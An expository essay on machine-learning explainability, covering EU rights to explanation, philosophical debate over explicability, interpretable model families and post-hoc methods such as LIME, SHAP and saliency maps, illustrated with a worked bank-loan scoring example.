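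The EU Court of Justice addressed the question in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer not creditworthy enough. The Court ruled that such customers can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step in the computation would be enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the customer may see.

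A bank could satisfy much of this by telling our applicant that it scores people on income and savings, counting savings double, and that it would have approved her if her savings had been 0.5 instead of −1. The last part is a *counterfactual explanation*, a statement of how the input would need to have been different for the model to give another output. It explains the bank's score, but not whether saving more would make her more likely to repay.

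The ruling makes explicability, in the sense of a usable account, a different legal requirement from interpretability. A company whose analysts fully understand its model can still break the law by sending a customer only the formula. The ruling is mainly about intelligibility, but other parts of the GDPR cover some of accountability by giving people the right to have a human review an automated decision and to contest it. The Court saw the explanation as something people need to use those rights.

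Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies to certain high-risk systems, including most that assess people's creditworthiness, when a decision has a significant adverse effect on someone. Unlike the GDPR right, it can cover decisions that a human makes based on an AI system's output. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right.

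Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law entered into force in July 2026 and, as *The National Law Review* reported that month, moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers uses such as credit scoring. Because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, applicants may get little use from it before December 2027, whatever its formal start date.

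### Opaque models that seem easier to understand

Users may find an opaque model easier to understand than an interpretable one. Christian Herzog raises this problem in *On the risk of confusing interpretability with explicability* (2021), a comment that compares black-box models with white-box models, whose workings people can inspect. White-box models can contain more knowledge about their subject, but they are more complicated to use and lack tools that would help developers present them to users. Black-box models now come with attractive and fairly standardised explanation software, which makes them seem more intelligible.

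Suppose a clinic has to choose between two programs that predict a patient's blood sugar. One consists of equations for how the body absorbs glucose and responds to insulin, and a specialist could check each one. The other is a neural network with an off-the-shelf program that draws a bar chart of what raised or lowered each prediction. A doctor unused to reading equations may well feel that she understands the network better. But nobody can follow the network's computation, and the chart may misdescribe it.

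Herzog concludes that researchers should build efficient tools for making white-box models explicable. Leblanc (2023) similarly argues in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* that interpretability and explainability are not substitutes for each other. Because researchers see them as independent routes to the same end, Leblanc says, they develop explanation techniques for complex black boxes, while people who work on interpretable models ignore the many existing explanation tools.

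The bank example supports this, since someone still has to turn even a very simple formula into an explanation the applicant can use. This is easier with a readable model, because the writer can check the explanation against the formula.

### Do we need a principle of explicability?

Some critics accept that explanations matter but see no need for a separate principle. As Adams reports, Ursin and colleagues argue that the four medical principles already require everything that explicability would add in medicine. Doctors have to explain their reasoning to help prevent harm, patients need honest information to make their own choices, and justice requires that patients can appeal. Cortese and colleagues add that if explicability is valuable only alongside other principles, it depends on them and isn't a principle itself.

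Adams replies that an ethical principle doesn't have to be a final end. He thinks the medical principles themselves get their authority from a middle position between general moral theory and the practical demands of medicine, and that explicability can occupy one too. He illustrates the need for it with a model that predicts which pneumonia patients are likely to die. The model had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk, which was true only because hospitals had treated them especially aggressively. A doctor who relied on the model might send asthma patients home. Someone who knows about lungs could spot this mistake, but Adams thinks the deeper problem is that an opaque model might contain any number of others. If an opaque model led a hospital to neglect a group of patients, people would also struggle to establish who was responsible.

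This dispute is partly about how to organise a theory of ethics. Both sides think doctors owe patients explanations, and a hospital could follow the same rules whichever side is right.

Adams also considers the objection that explicability holds AI to a double standard, since doctors can't always explain their decisions either. He answers that a doctor's decisions, unlike an AI system's, can be explained by the social environment in which she works. This is a reasonable distinction, but it concerns where an explanation comes from and doesn't show that the explanation of a doctor's decision is any more accurate.

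Robbins has a more radical objection to the principle. He agrees that some decisions, such as refusing a loan, need explanations. But he thinks the need comes from the decision and the harm it might do, not from the kind of thing that made it. A parent will want to know why a child hit her brother but not why she suddenly started dancing, and it would be odd to require that all children be explicable. Similarly, he sees no reason to demand explanations from AI systems whose decisions carry little risk. A strict principle of explicability would rule out one system he cites, which listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It recognised 93% of cases, compared with 73% for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average.

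Floridi and colleagues can answer part of this, because their recommendation on explanations covers only "socially significant decisions". Robbins anticipates this answer and replies that once the principle specifies which decisions need explaining, it is about decisions and no longer about AI in particular. This seems right, but a rule that applies to all decision-makers can still need special attention where one kind of decision-maker tends to break it.

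Robbins's main argument rests on the purpose of the principle of explicability, which he takes to be *meaningful human control*. A person has this control if they can accept, disregard, challenge or overrule the system's decision. If a bank tells an applicant that her debts are too high for her income, she may not know whether they are high enough to justify a refusal. A loan officer would know, so Robbins thinks the explanation should go primarily to the officer. He accepts that the applicant may also need one for other ethical purposes, such as contesting an error.

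The loan officer can use the explanation only if she already knows which considerations are acceptable. She has to know, for instance, that a high income relative to rent is a good reason to approve a loan and that being short is not a good reason to refuse one. But if the bank already knows which considerations are acceptable, a programmer can write them directly into an ordinary program. Robbins argues that this creates a catch-22, in which the explanations are useful only where machine learning is unnecessary.

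The argument does not justify its step from knowing which considerations are acceptable to knowing how to use them. The bank may be confident that income and savings are legitimate grounds for a decision without knowing that savings should count twice as much as income. A learning algorithm can find those weights in past cases. People can also recognise a bad reason without having a complete list of good ones, just as an editor can spot a bad sentence without being able to list all the good ones.

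Robbins could reply that the weights need justifying too, and that a loan officer can't justify them just by looking at them. But the bank can test the weights against repayment records, and the result may be a readable formula that a machine has learned. Robbins (2019) mostly contrasts opaque machine learning with rules that people write by hand, and such a formula doesn't fit well into either category.

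*When is Explainable AI Useful?* (Robbins, 2025) sets aside models that are explainable by design and considers only post-hoc explanations of individual outputs. Robbins argues that the ethical value of these explanations depends on whether people can check the output in some other way. If an algorithm classifies a mole as cancerous, a doctor can do a biopsy, which gives her all the control over the diagnosis that an explanation was supposed to provide. Other outputs can't be tested like this. If an algorithm picks someone as the best candidate for a job, her later success doesn't show that the choice was correct, because someone else might have done even better.

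The biopsy example works less well for negative results. If the algorithm classifies a mole as harmless, the doctor may never order a biopsy, so a cancer could go unnoticed for some time. Lending has the same problem, since a bank finds out whether the people it approves repay their loans but not whether the people it refuses would have.

Robbins treats a refused loan as a case where people can't verify the output, and he agrees that an explanation looks valuable there. If it showed that the model had relied on the applicant's race, a loan officer could reject the decision. But a bank would normally leave race out of the data, and the model might pick up a stand-in for it, such as an address or a combination of features that nobody would recognise, so the explanation would look harmless. More generally, he compares a post-hoc explanation to a translation from a language that nobody can read.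 People can't tell whether the translation is good, because if they could read the original they wouldn't need one.

He concludes that post-hoc explanations have no ethical value, although they can have *epistemic* value, meaning they can help people learn things. An explanation that points to an unexpected feature of cancerous moles could give researchers a hypothesis to test, even if it described the model imperfectly. Where people need interpretability for ethical reasons, he advises avoiding black boxes, which is close to Rudin's position.

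The translation comparison is too pessimistic. People can't read a neural network's reasoning, but they can change its inputs and see whether its outputs change as the explanation implies. These tests can expose a bad explanation, although they can conflict, as Shanklin and colleagues found, and passing them doesn't show that an explanation is complete. Robbins makes a stronger argument about stand-ins for race, since a loan officer may not recognise one even in an accurate explanation. But interpretable models have the same problem, because an address has the same connection with race in a formula that everyone can read.

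Herzog (2022), in *On the Ethical and Epistemological Utility of Explicable AI in Medicine*, defends a more favourable view. He adopts Floridi's combination of intelligibility and accountability and argues against the attitude that "whatever heals is right", according to which a medical system only has to work. He argues that explicable algorithms strengthen autonomy, beneficence and fairness, help in direct contact between patients and physicians, and over the longer term let medical practice inform research. A physician who can see why a treatment was recommended can disagree with it, or look for one that fits better with how the patient wants to live.

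Herzog, writing before Robbins's 2025 paper, raises a point that the biopsy example leaves out. A biopsy can settle whether a mole is cancerous, but no test settles which treatment a patient should prefer, and she may need to know the reasons for a recommendation to choose. Robbins's doubts about the accuracy of post-hoc explanations would still apply here, but they would not apply in the same way to a model whose reasons the physician could read directly. The two positions are largely compatible, because Herzog describes what good explanations would do for patients and physicians, and Robbins doubts that post-hoc methods can supply them.

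## Which models are interpretable, and by what test?

A bank or hospital that follows Robbins's advice to avoid black boxes has to know which models people can read. Models of the same type, such as linear models or decision trees, range from two parameters to many thousands, so the type alone doesn't show whether people can read a model. Lipton instead suggests three tests, one for the whole model, one for its parts and one for the algorithm that trained it, and a model can pass one while failing another.

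### Three tests of transparency

A model is *simulatable* if a person can use the input and the parameters to work through every calculation that leads to the prediction in reasonable time. The bank's score, f = I + 2·S, is simulatable because a loan officer can work it out in her head. Lipton accepts that "reasonable" is subjective, but he thinks human cognition is limited enough that people would disagree about it by no more than a few orders of magnitude.

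*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. In the bank's score, the 2 means that one more unit of savings adds 2 to the score if income stays the same. Someone with our applicant's income and savings of 0 would score −1 instead of −3. The inputs need a meaning too, so the score would fail the test if the bank replaced savings with an obscure combination of fifty account records.

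*Algorithmic transparency* concerns training. For a simple enough linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a single best set of weights, even on unseen data. Lipton says researchers have no such guarantee for deep neural networks, whose training methods work well in practice for unclear reasons.

*Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) uses this last term differently, applying it to the procedure that turns an input into an output. Its example is a nearest-neighbour model, which finds the most similar past case and copies its outcome. That procedure is clear, but its clarity has little to do with training, since such a model mostly just stores its data.

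Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat the tests as nested, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This doesn't follow from Lipton's definitions. If the bank deleted its column names, a clerk could still calculate x₁ + 2·x₂ in seconds without knowing what either input meant, so the model would be simulatable but not decomposable.

Researchers can also measure the degree to which a model passes a test of interpretability. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) did this with a survey. It measured simulatability with multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and decomposability with questions about how the formula behaves as one variable moves through an interval. According to the paper, there is no standard protocol for measuring either property.

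### How the main model families do

**Linear models** multiply each feature by a weight and add the results. At ten seconds per multiplication, a person would need about 14 hours to work through 5,000 features for one applicant. Lipton therefore denies that linear models are intrinsically interpretable, and says that a compact neural network can be more transparent than a linear model with enough features. A *sparse* linear model, in which most weights are zero, avoids this problem.

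The weights can also be harder to interpret than they look. If the bank dropped savings and refitted its model to income alone, the best weight on income would rise from 1 to 2. People with higher incomes tend to save more, so the income weight would now partly account for savings too. Both weights are right for their models, but the weight on income depends on which other features the model includes. In Lipton's example, flu vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes old age.

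A **decision tree** is a series of questions, such as whether income meets a threshold, and each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. Each question is easy to understand, so trees do well on decomposability. But a tree with twenty questions on every path has more than a million endpoints. A loan officer could follow one applicant's path in a few minutes but couldn't take in the whole tree. Lipton suggests that simulatability may therefore need two versions, one based on the model's total size and one on the work needed for a single prediction. This tree fails only the first, while a tree thousands of questions deep would fail both.

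The same decisions can also be simple in one form and complicated in another. The bank approves everyone on or above the sloping line I + 2·S = 0. A tree that splits on one feature at a time can only approximate this line with a staircase, which needs more steps to fit the line more closely.

**Rule lists** contain if-then rules in a fixed order, and the first rule that fits a case decides it. Marcinkevičs and Vogt describe *falling* rule lists, in which the estimated risk goes down with each rule, so a doctor sees the rules for the highest-risk patients first. A long list fails simulatability. Its later rules are also hard to understand separately, since the fortieth rule applies only to cases that the first 39 did not fit. Related models called *integer risk scores* add up a few features with whole-number weights, as the bank's score does with weights of 1 and 2.

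**Generalised additive models** replace each weight with a curve:

g(y) = s₁(x₁) + s₂(x₂) + … + sₚ(xₚ)

Here each s is the curve for one feature, and g is a fixed function that puts the prediction y on a scale where the effects add up. In a loan model, the curve for savings might add 2 for the first unit above average and 0.5 for the next. To make a prediction, a person reads a value off each curve and adds the values. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) says that these models mostly meet the test of decomposability. They become hard to simulate when there are many curves, and the basic form can't represent an effect of savings that applies only to people with low incomes. Researchers can add terms for pairs of features and draw them as heat maps, but twenty features have 190 possible pairs.

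**Prototype models** classify a case by its resemblance to learned examples. In *This Looks Like That* (2019), Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li and colleagues built an image classifier that compares parts of a bird photograph with parts of training photographs, then adds up the weighted similarities to score each species. A person can follow the addition and look at the examples. But a neural network computes the similarities, and it may rate two patches as similar for reasons nobody can see, so the model fails the simulatability test.

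**Concept bottleneck models** also put a readable step after an opaque one. A network first predicts concepts that people have named, and a second function, often linear, predicts the answer from them. With knee X-rays, the concepts might be bone spurs and a narrowed joint, and the answer might be the severity of arthritis. A doctor can check how the concepts lead to the answer but not how the network detected the concepts in the image. A concept's name can also be misleading, because the variable may carry information that the name doesn't cover, which researchers call *concept leakage*. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a variable called "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender.

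*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* assigns each of its methods mainly to one of Lipton's tests, but finds no consistent and objective way to compare interpretability between families. Interpretability can also be judged by what people can do with the models.

### Do people make better decisions with a model they can read?

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments, with 3,800 participants in total, in which members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. In the first experiment, they randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups of about 250. Four groups had a model with two or eight features and visible or hidden weights, and the fifth had no model. Everyone saw the same facts about each apartment, and all four versions of the model gave the same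 predictions, so the versions differed only in presentation.

After ten practice apartments, the participants worked through twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, which is unusual, and the model's predictions for them were much too high.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, so it was the most simulatable version. But they didn't follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, even though the model was more accurate than they were. On the unusual apartments, people who could see the weights were less likely to correct the model's mistake than people who had a black box.

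The later experiments looked for the reason. Scaling the prices down to typical American levels gave much the same results. When participants made their own estimate before seeing the model, those with visible weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth experiment, the disadvantage of visible weights essentially disappeared among participants who saw a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual. This suggests that people had been too focused on the weights to notice the extra bathrooms.

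The participants were laypeople recruited online, and an experienced loan officer might notice an odd application without a note. Even so, the experiments show that predicting a model's output and catching its errors are different skills, and that a change in presentation can improve one while harming the other.

*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) tested whether people could use post-hoc explanations to tell which of two black-box models was more accurate. The simplest method, a type of linear model, worked best. The number of features had no detectable effect. But people who saw random explanations still chose correctly 54.8% of the time, so small advantages over guessing don't mean much in this study. The two studies give some support to simple explanations, but neither justifies assuming that a more transparent model leads to better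 decisions.

### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that an explanation that differs from a black-box model must sometimes be wrong about it. If the explanation matched the model perfectly, it could replace the model.

Suppose the bank kept its formula secret and told people only that it refuses anyone with below-average savings. Given how income and savings vary in the loan example, this simple rule agrees with the score for about 89% of applicants. The other 11% would get decisions that contradict the explanation. Even when the rule and the score agree, as they do for our applicant, the explanation leaves out her income. The bank could fix this by publishing f = I + 2·S, but then it would have no reason to use anything more complicated.

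The argument works best against explanations meant to describe the whole model. A narrower statement can be incomplete without being false. "You would have been approved with savings of 0.5" is true whether a formula or an unreadable network produced our applicant's score. Rudin could reply that the applicant can't check this without access to the model, and that she learns very little from it about how the model treats anyone else.

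Rudin also argues that an interpretable alternative often exists. When data are limited, many different models usually predict about equally well. Leo Breiman called this the *Rashomon effect*, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Rudin reasons that if there are many good models, at least one is probably simple. Her best-known example is a list of three rules that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, using only age, sex and number of previous offences. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts.

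This reasoning makes a simple model likely but doesn't guarantee one. The Rashomon effect also complicates explanation. Imagine that the bank records each applicant's average account balance, B, and that B has equalled S for everyone so far. Then these three formulas give identical scores on all past cases:

- I + 2·S
- I + S + B
- I + 50·S − 48·B

A reader of the last formula would think that a high balance counts heavily against an applicant. Madsen and colleagues cite research showing that equally accurate models can produce contradictory explanations of the same input. They treat this as a problem for post-hoc methods, but it affects interpretable models too. Anyone can read each of these formulas correctly, but the reasons the bank gives will depend on which formula it chose.

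### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

At least for structured data with meaningful features, such as income or blood pressure, Rudin rejects as a myth many researchers' assumption that the most accurate models are the hardest to understand. She adds that an understandable model can end up more accurate, because its developers can see what is wrong with it and improve the data.

The evidence mostly supports her on data of this kind. Marcinkevičs and Vogt report that generalised additive models with pairwise terms matched uninterpretable models in a study of pneumonia risk. A comparison by Kruschel and colleagues, which *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* cites, also found strong evidence against the supposed trade-off, though it focused on additive models.

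*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. The best at predicting quantities were a modern kind of additive model and *symbolic regression*, which searches for a formula that fits the data. No method was consistently best at sorting cases into two classes. The study gives a bank good reason to try several interpretable models before giving up on them. It can't show how much accuracy the bank would lose compared with a black box, because all sixteen methods count as interpretable. Methods that search for especially compact models took much longer to train.

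For text and images, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue in *Justifiability and AI* that a simple model as accurate as a complex one may be very difficult to find, and sometimes may not exist. They suggest asking whether a small number of quantities can capture what matters in the data. Two are enough in the bank example, but a photograph may have a million pixels, none of which means much alone.

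Rudin points to image classifiers that kept their accuracy under interpretability constraints, including the prototype model described above. But these models still rely on a network that nobody can simulate. They show that developers can add a readable final step with little loss of accuracy, which is a weaker result than matching a black box's accuracy with a model that people can read throughout.

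### The medical objection

In medicine, even a small loss of accuracy could kill patients. The philosopher Alex John London argues that a blanket preference for simpler models is a "lethal prejudice" unless there is evidence of a compensating benefit. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and London thinks patients care more about whether a treatment works than about whether their doctor can explain it.

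Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical Artificial Intelligence*, defend interpretability against this objection. They argue that a model's effect on patients depends on what doctors do with its output as well as on its accuracy. A doctor may ignore an accurate system because she doesn't understand it. Accuracy also isn't always a doctor's main concern. One pathologist in a study they cite only wanted the system to point out suspicious areas, since a human would examine them anyway. Hatherley and colleagues conclude that a less accurate but more interpretable system may sometimes be better for patients.

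Hatherley and colleagues are right that accuracy doesn't guarantee better health, but their argument also depends on doctors responding better to interpretable systems. They cite research in which people were more likely to reject an algorithm's advice when they found it opaque. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found no such difference, and in their study people were worse at catching a model's serious mistakes when they could see its weights. That study was about predicting apartment prices, not medicine, so it doesn't refute Hatherley and colleagues. But it does give hospitals a reason to test how their own doctors perform with each system, as well as comparing the systems' accuracy.

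Rudin's position partly avoids the dilemma. As Hatherley and colleagues report, she would rule out black boxes for high-stakes decisions unless someone has shown that no interpretable model is equally accurate. This allows a black box that is clearly better, but developers have to look for an interpretable alternative first.

Babic and colleagues agree with London that people can trust a system without understanding it, provided that it is reliable and its use is ethically justified. They also argue that understanding doesn't guarantee trust. Their example is a transparent algorithm for allocating donor organs that is fair except that it penalises patients who drive red sports cars. Anyone who understood it would trust it less. This example seems to me a good argument for interpretability, because people who read the algorithm could find the rule and remove it.

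### Language models built to be interpretable

A large language model produces text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. These models have billions of parameters and are among the hardest to replace with something simple. In 2026 the company Guide Labs presented Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters and a concept bottleneck. Madsen and colleagues, who built it, want users to be able to find out which parts of the input affected an output, which concepts contributed to it, and which training texts resemble it. They set five conditions:

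1. The variables in an explanation take part in computing the output.
2. The explanation correctly predicts what happens when someone changes those variables.
3. Training has prepared the model for such changes.
4. The human descriptions of the variables are accurate.
5. The variables account for a specified share of the prediction, and the explanation reports whatever is left over.

The team used a language model to tag 44 million short passages and grouped the tags into more than 33,000 concepts. They then trained a smaller model to label the full training data with these concepts. Steerling learns to predict both the text and the labels.

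The bottleneck sits between the main network and the output. It gives each possible token y a score, ℓ, that is a sum:

ℓ(y) = contributions of the concepts + remainder

For instance, the token "goal" might have a score of 4.5, with 3 from the concept "football", 1 from "journalism" and 0.5 from the remainder. Removing the football contribution would lower the score to exactly 1.5. Extra terms in the training objective keep the concepts close to their labels and discourage reliance on the remainder.

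Steerling is also trained to fill in hidden tokens, a method called *masked diffusion*. Hiding an input word to see how much it mattered therefore gives the model a kind of input it was trained on. With an ordinary language model, an input with a blanked-out word may be so unlike the training data that the change in output shows little about the word's usual role.

To measure how the concept bottleneck affects performance, the team trained models with and without it on equal computing budgets that spanned a thousandfold range. They report a small penalty that stayed fixed as scale increased. Steerling's average benchmark performance was within about 10% of that of open models of similar size, which had used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This comparison is encouraging, but it can't isolate the effect of interpretability, because the other models also had more training. All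 of these results come from the developer, and the claim that the penalty would stay small in the largest commercial models is an extrapolation.

Much of Steerling remains opaque. Nobody can follow how the main network decides which concepts apply, and Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to make the entire model understandable. The remainder has no human description. The search for related training texts finds similar passages, which may not be the ones that influenced the output. By Lipton's tests, Steerling is decomposable at one layer and far from simulatable.

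The concept names are also imperfect. In one study, nine people looked at the words most strongly associated with each of 100 concepts. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses and judged the words incoherent or noisy in 17%. In a second round on 34 concepts, raters scored how well the names fit, giving automatically generated names an average of 3.98 out of 5 and names written by people 3.50. The names therefore describe the word lists reasonably well, but the study didn't test whether the variables inside Steerling mean the same thing. For that, the team relies on a language model as a judge.

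Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, argues that a model should have several checkpoints that people can read and alter before it produces its output, because a single readable layer may not reveal where a multi-step computation went wrong. A customer-service system, for example, could show the size of a refund before paying it. Yang doesn't ask for every part of the model to be readable, because language models represent far more concepts than they have internal dimensions, and giving each concept its own dimension would drastically reduce what they can represent.

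The proposed design combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. In one existing system, people can read the steps of a logical proof, while a network scores how similar the terms are within each step. Yang identifies several obstacles to doing this with a general-purpose language model, including that nobody has a set of symbols broad enough to cover everything such a model deals with, although the Cyc project began trying to build one in the 1980s. Most existing combinations also work only on a specific task, and it is unclear which kinds of knowledge should go into rules and which into the network. Yang's paper is a proposal without a trained model, so the downsides of adding these checkpoints are still unknown.

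## What do explanations made after training show?

Banks and hospitals use many models that have no step a person can read, but they still have to explain them. They can use post-hoc methods, which explain a model after it is trained, though Rudin objects that these explanations must sometimes be wrong about the model. How much this matters depends on what an explanation is supposed to show, and the main post-hoc methods show quite different things.

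### Imitating the model around one case

A *surrogate* is a simple model that imitates a complex one. A surrogate for an entire neural network would usually be inaccurate or too large to read. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, therefore proposed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which imitates the model only near the case that needs explaining. Suppose a network has classified a piece of text. LIME then works as follows:

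1. It makes many altered copies of the text by deleting words at random.
2. It runs each copy through the network and records the score.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is higher for copies that are closer to the original.
4. It fits a linear model with only a few terms to the weighted results.

The terms of this linear model show which words raised or lowered the score. In symbols, the explanation of a case x is

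ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

where f is the black box and G is a set of simple models. L measures how badly a simple model g imitates f near x, and Ω measures how complex g is, for example by counting its non-zero weights. "Argmin" means that LIME picks the g that makes the sum smallest. For linear surrogates, Ribeiro and colleagues use

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

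πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The sum covers all the altered copies z, and z′ records which words each copy keeps. D is the distance between a copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

The bank's score is already linear, so a surrogate fitted to income and savings would recover its weights, 1 and 2. Suppose another lender uses the same formula but counts savings only up to 1. Around our applicant, LIME would still return 1 and 2. Around someone with savings of 3, it would return 1 and 0, because small changes in savings don't affect the score there. Each explanation is correct only in its own neighbourhood. If σ is large, the copies fall on both sides of the cap and the savings weight falls between 0 and 2. The user has to choose σ, and no choice is correct for every purpose. The copies are also random, so two runs can give different weights. *Why Should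 You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that this kind of uncertainty is large enough to need attention.

LIME can still expose serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Testing on held-out posts couldn't reveal the problem because those posts had the same pattern.

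Ribeiro and colleagues also describe cases that LIME can't handle. For images, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words. If a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro", no set of patches can explain the label, because the colour covers the whole picture. If the model's output is highly nonlinear even close to x, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the altered copies and reporting the result to the user.

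### Dividing a score among the features

Instead of imitating the model, an analyst can divide its output among the features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, did this with the *Shapley value*, which game theorists use to share a team's winnings among its players. Their method is called SHAP. The features are the players, and the winnings are the difference between this applicant's score and the average score. How much a feature adds can depend on which features are already known, so the Shapley value averages over every order in which they could become known:

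φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! · (|F| − |T| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ]

Here φᵢ is the number for feature i, F is the set of all features, and the sum covers every set T of features that doesn't include i. The term v(T) is the expected score when only the features in T are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in T come before i.

Lundberg and Lee consider all methods that explain a prediction by adding up one number per feature. They prove that only Shapley values have three properties together:

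- The numbers, plus a base value, add up to the model's output.
- A missing feature gets zero.
- If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its number doesn't fall.

LIME's usual settings don't guarantee the first and last of these.

The theorem doesn't specify how to calculate v(T). If the bank knows only our applicant's income, it has to assume something about her savings. It can draw them from the whole population, whose average savings are 0. This gives the *marginal* Shapley value. Drawing them from people with the same income gives the *conditional* Shapley value. Income and savings have the same variance and a correlation of 0.5, so people with an income of −1 have average savings of 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5, and people with savings of −1 have an average income of −0.5.

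| Known features | Expected score, marginal | Expected score, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Income only | −1 + 2 × 0 = −1 | −1 + 2 × (−0.5) = −2 |
| Savings only | 0 + 2 × (−1) = −2 | −0.5 + 2 × (−1) = −2.5 |
| Both | −3 | −3 |

With two features there are only two orders, and each counts for half. The marginal values are

income: ½ × [(−1 − 0) + (−3 − (−2))] = −1

savings: ½ × [(−2 − 0) + (−3 − (−1))] = −2

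and the conditional values are

income: ½ × [(−2 − 0) + (−3 − (−2.5))] = −1.25

savings: ½ × [(−2.5 − 0) + (−3 − (−2))] = −1.75

Both pairs add up to −3. For a linear model, the marginal value is the feature's weight times its distance from the average, so anyone who knows the formula can calculate it. The conditional method gives income a larger share because learning that someone earns little also lowers our estimate of her savings.

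### Should correlated features share the credit?

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, which are hard to compute, so they approximated them with marginal expectations by assuming that the features are independent. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that SHAP should be defined with marginal expectations in the first place. In their example, two features are always equal, and the model returns the first and doesn't use the second. The conditional method still gives half of the credit to the second.

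The same thing can happen at the bank. Suppose the bank again records each applicant's average account balance, which has equalled savings for everyone so far, but still scores people with I + 2·S. For our applicant, the marginal values are −1 for income, −2 for savings and 0 for the balance, while the conditional values are −1 for all three. An applicant who received the conditional values would think her balance had counted against her, although the formula doesn't include it.

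Janzing and colleagues argue that a program's inputs cause its output, and that someone could set one input without changing the others, even if the quantities they represent always change together in the world. The marginal method describes what would then happen to the output. They stress that the method describes only the program, not the causes of anything outside the computer.

The problem with the marginal method is that it runs the model on combinations of features that few real people have. For example, it combines our applicant's savings of −1 with an income of 2, although people with that income have average savings of 1. This does no harm with the bank's formula, but a neural network trained on real applicants may give any output for such a combination. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates this with two correlated features, where some of the points used for the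 average lie well outside the training data. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional method in risk management for this reason.

Chen and colleagues, who hold that the choice depends on the purpose, tested both methods. They trained a model on data from a lending website to predict which borrowers would default. For each borrower, they ranked the features by their Shapley values and changed up to ten of them to their averages, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. The test more or less guaranteed this result, because their model was linear on the scale they measured, and on that scale a feature's marginal value is exactly how much setting it to its average changes the prediction. The experiment shows what marginal values are useful for, but it isn't independent evidence that they are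 better.

Chen and colleagues' second test used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes, trained a model that uses as few features as possible, and checked how many of the 40 each ranking recovered. The conditional ranking recovered more of them than the marginal ranking. When several genes are highly correlated, a sparse model may pick one of them fairly arbitrarily, so a biologist wants to see the others too. A different training method, which spreads weight among correlated genes, also improved the marginal method's results, so some of the problem was in the model and not in the explanation.

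Conditional values may also help an auditor find stand-ins for race, which Robbins worries a loan officer would miss. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths without body mass index, and the conditional method still gave body mass index some importance because it is correlated with features the model did use. An auditor could include race in the same way, though Chen and colleagues point out that she could also just check which features are correlated with race.

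For the notice to our applicant, the marginal values seem better, since she wants to know how the bank's formula used her figures. The term "Shapley values" doesn't specify a single method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that Sundararajan and Najmi found at least four versions in the literature.

### Maps of sensitive pixels

A *saliency map* highlights the parts of an image that matter to a classifier. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, produced one from the *gradient*, which measures how fast the score for a class changes as each pixel changes:

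w = ∂s/∂x at x = x₀

Here x₀ is the image and s is the network's score for a class such as "dog". The map shows the absolute value of w at each pixel. Bright pixels are those where a small change would affect the score the most.

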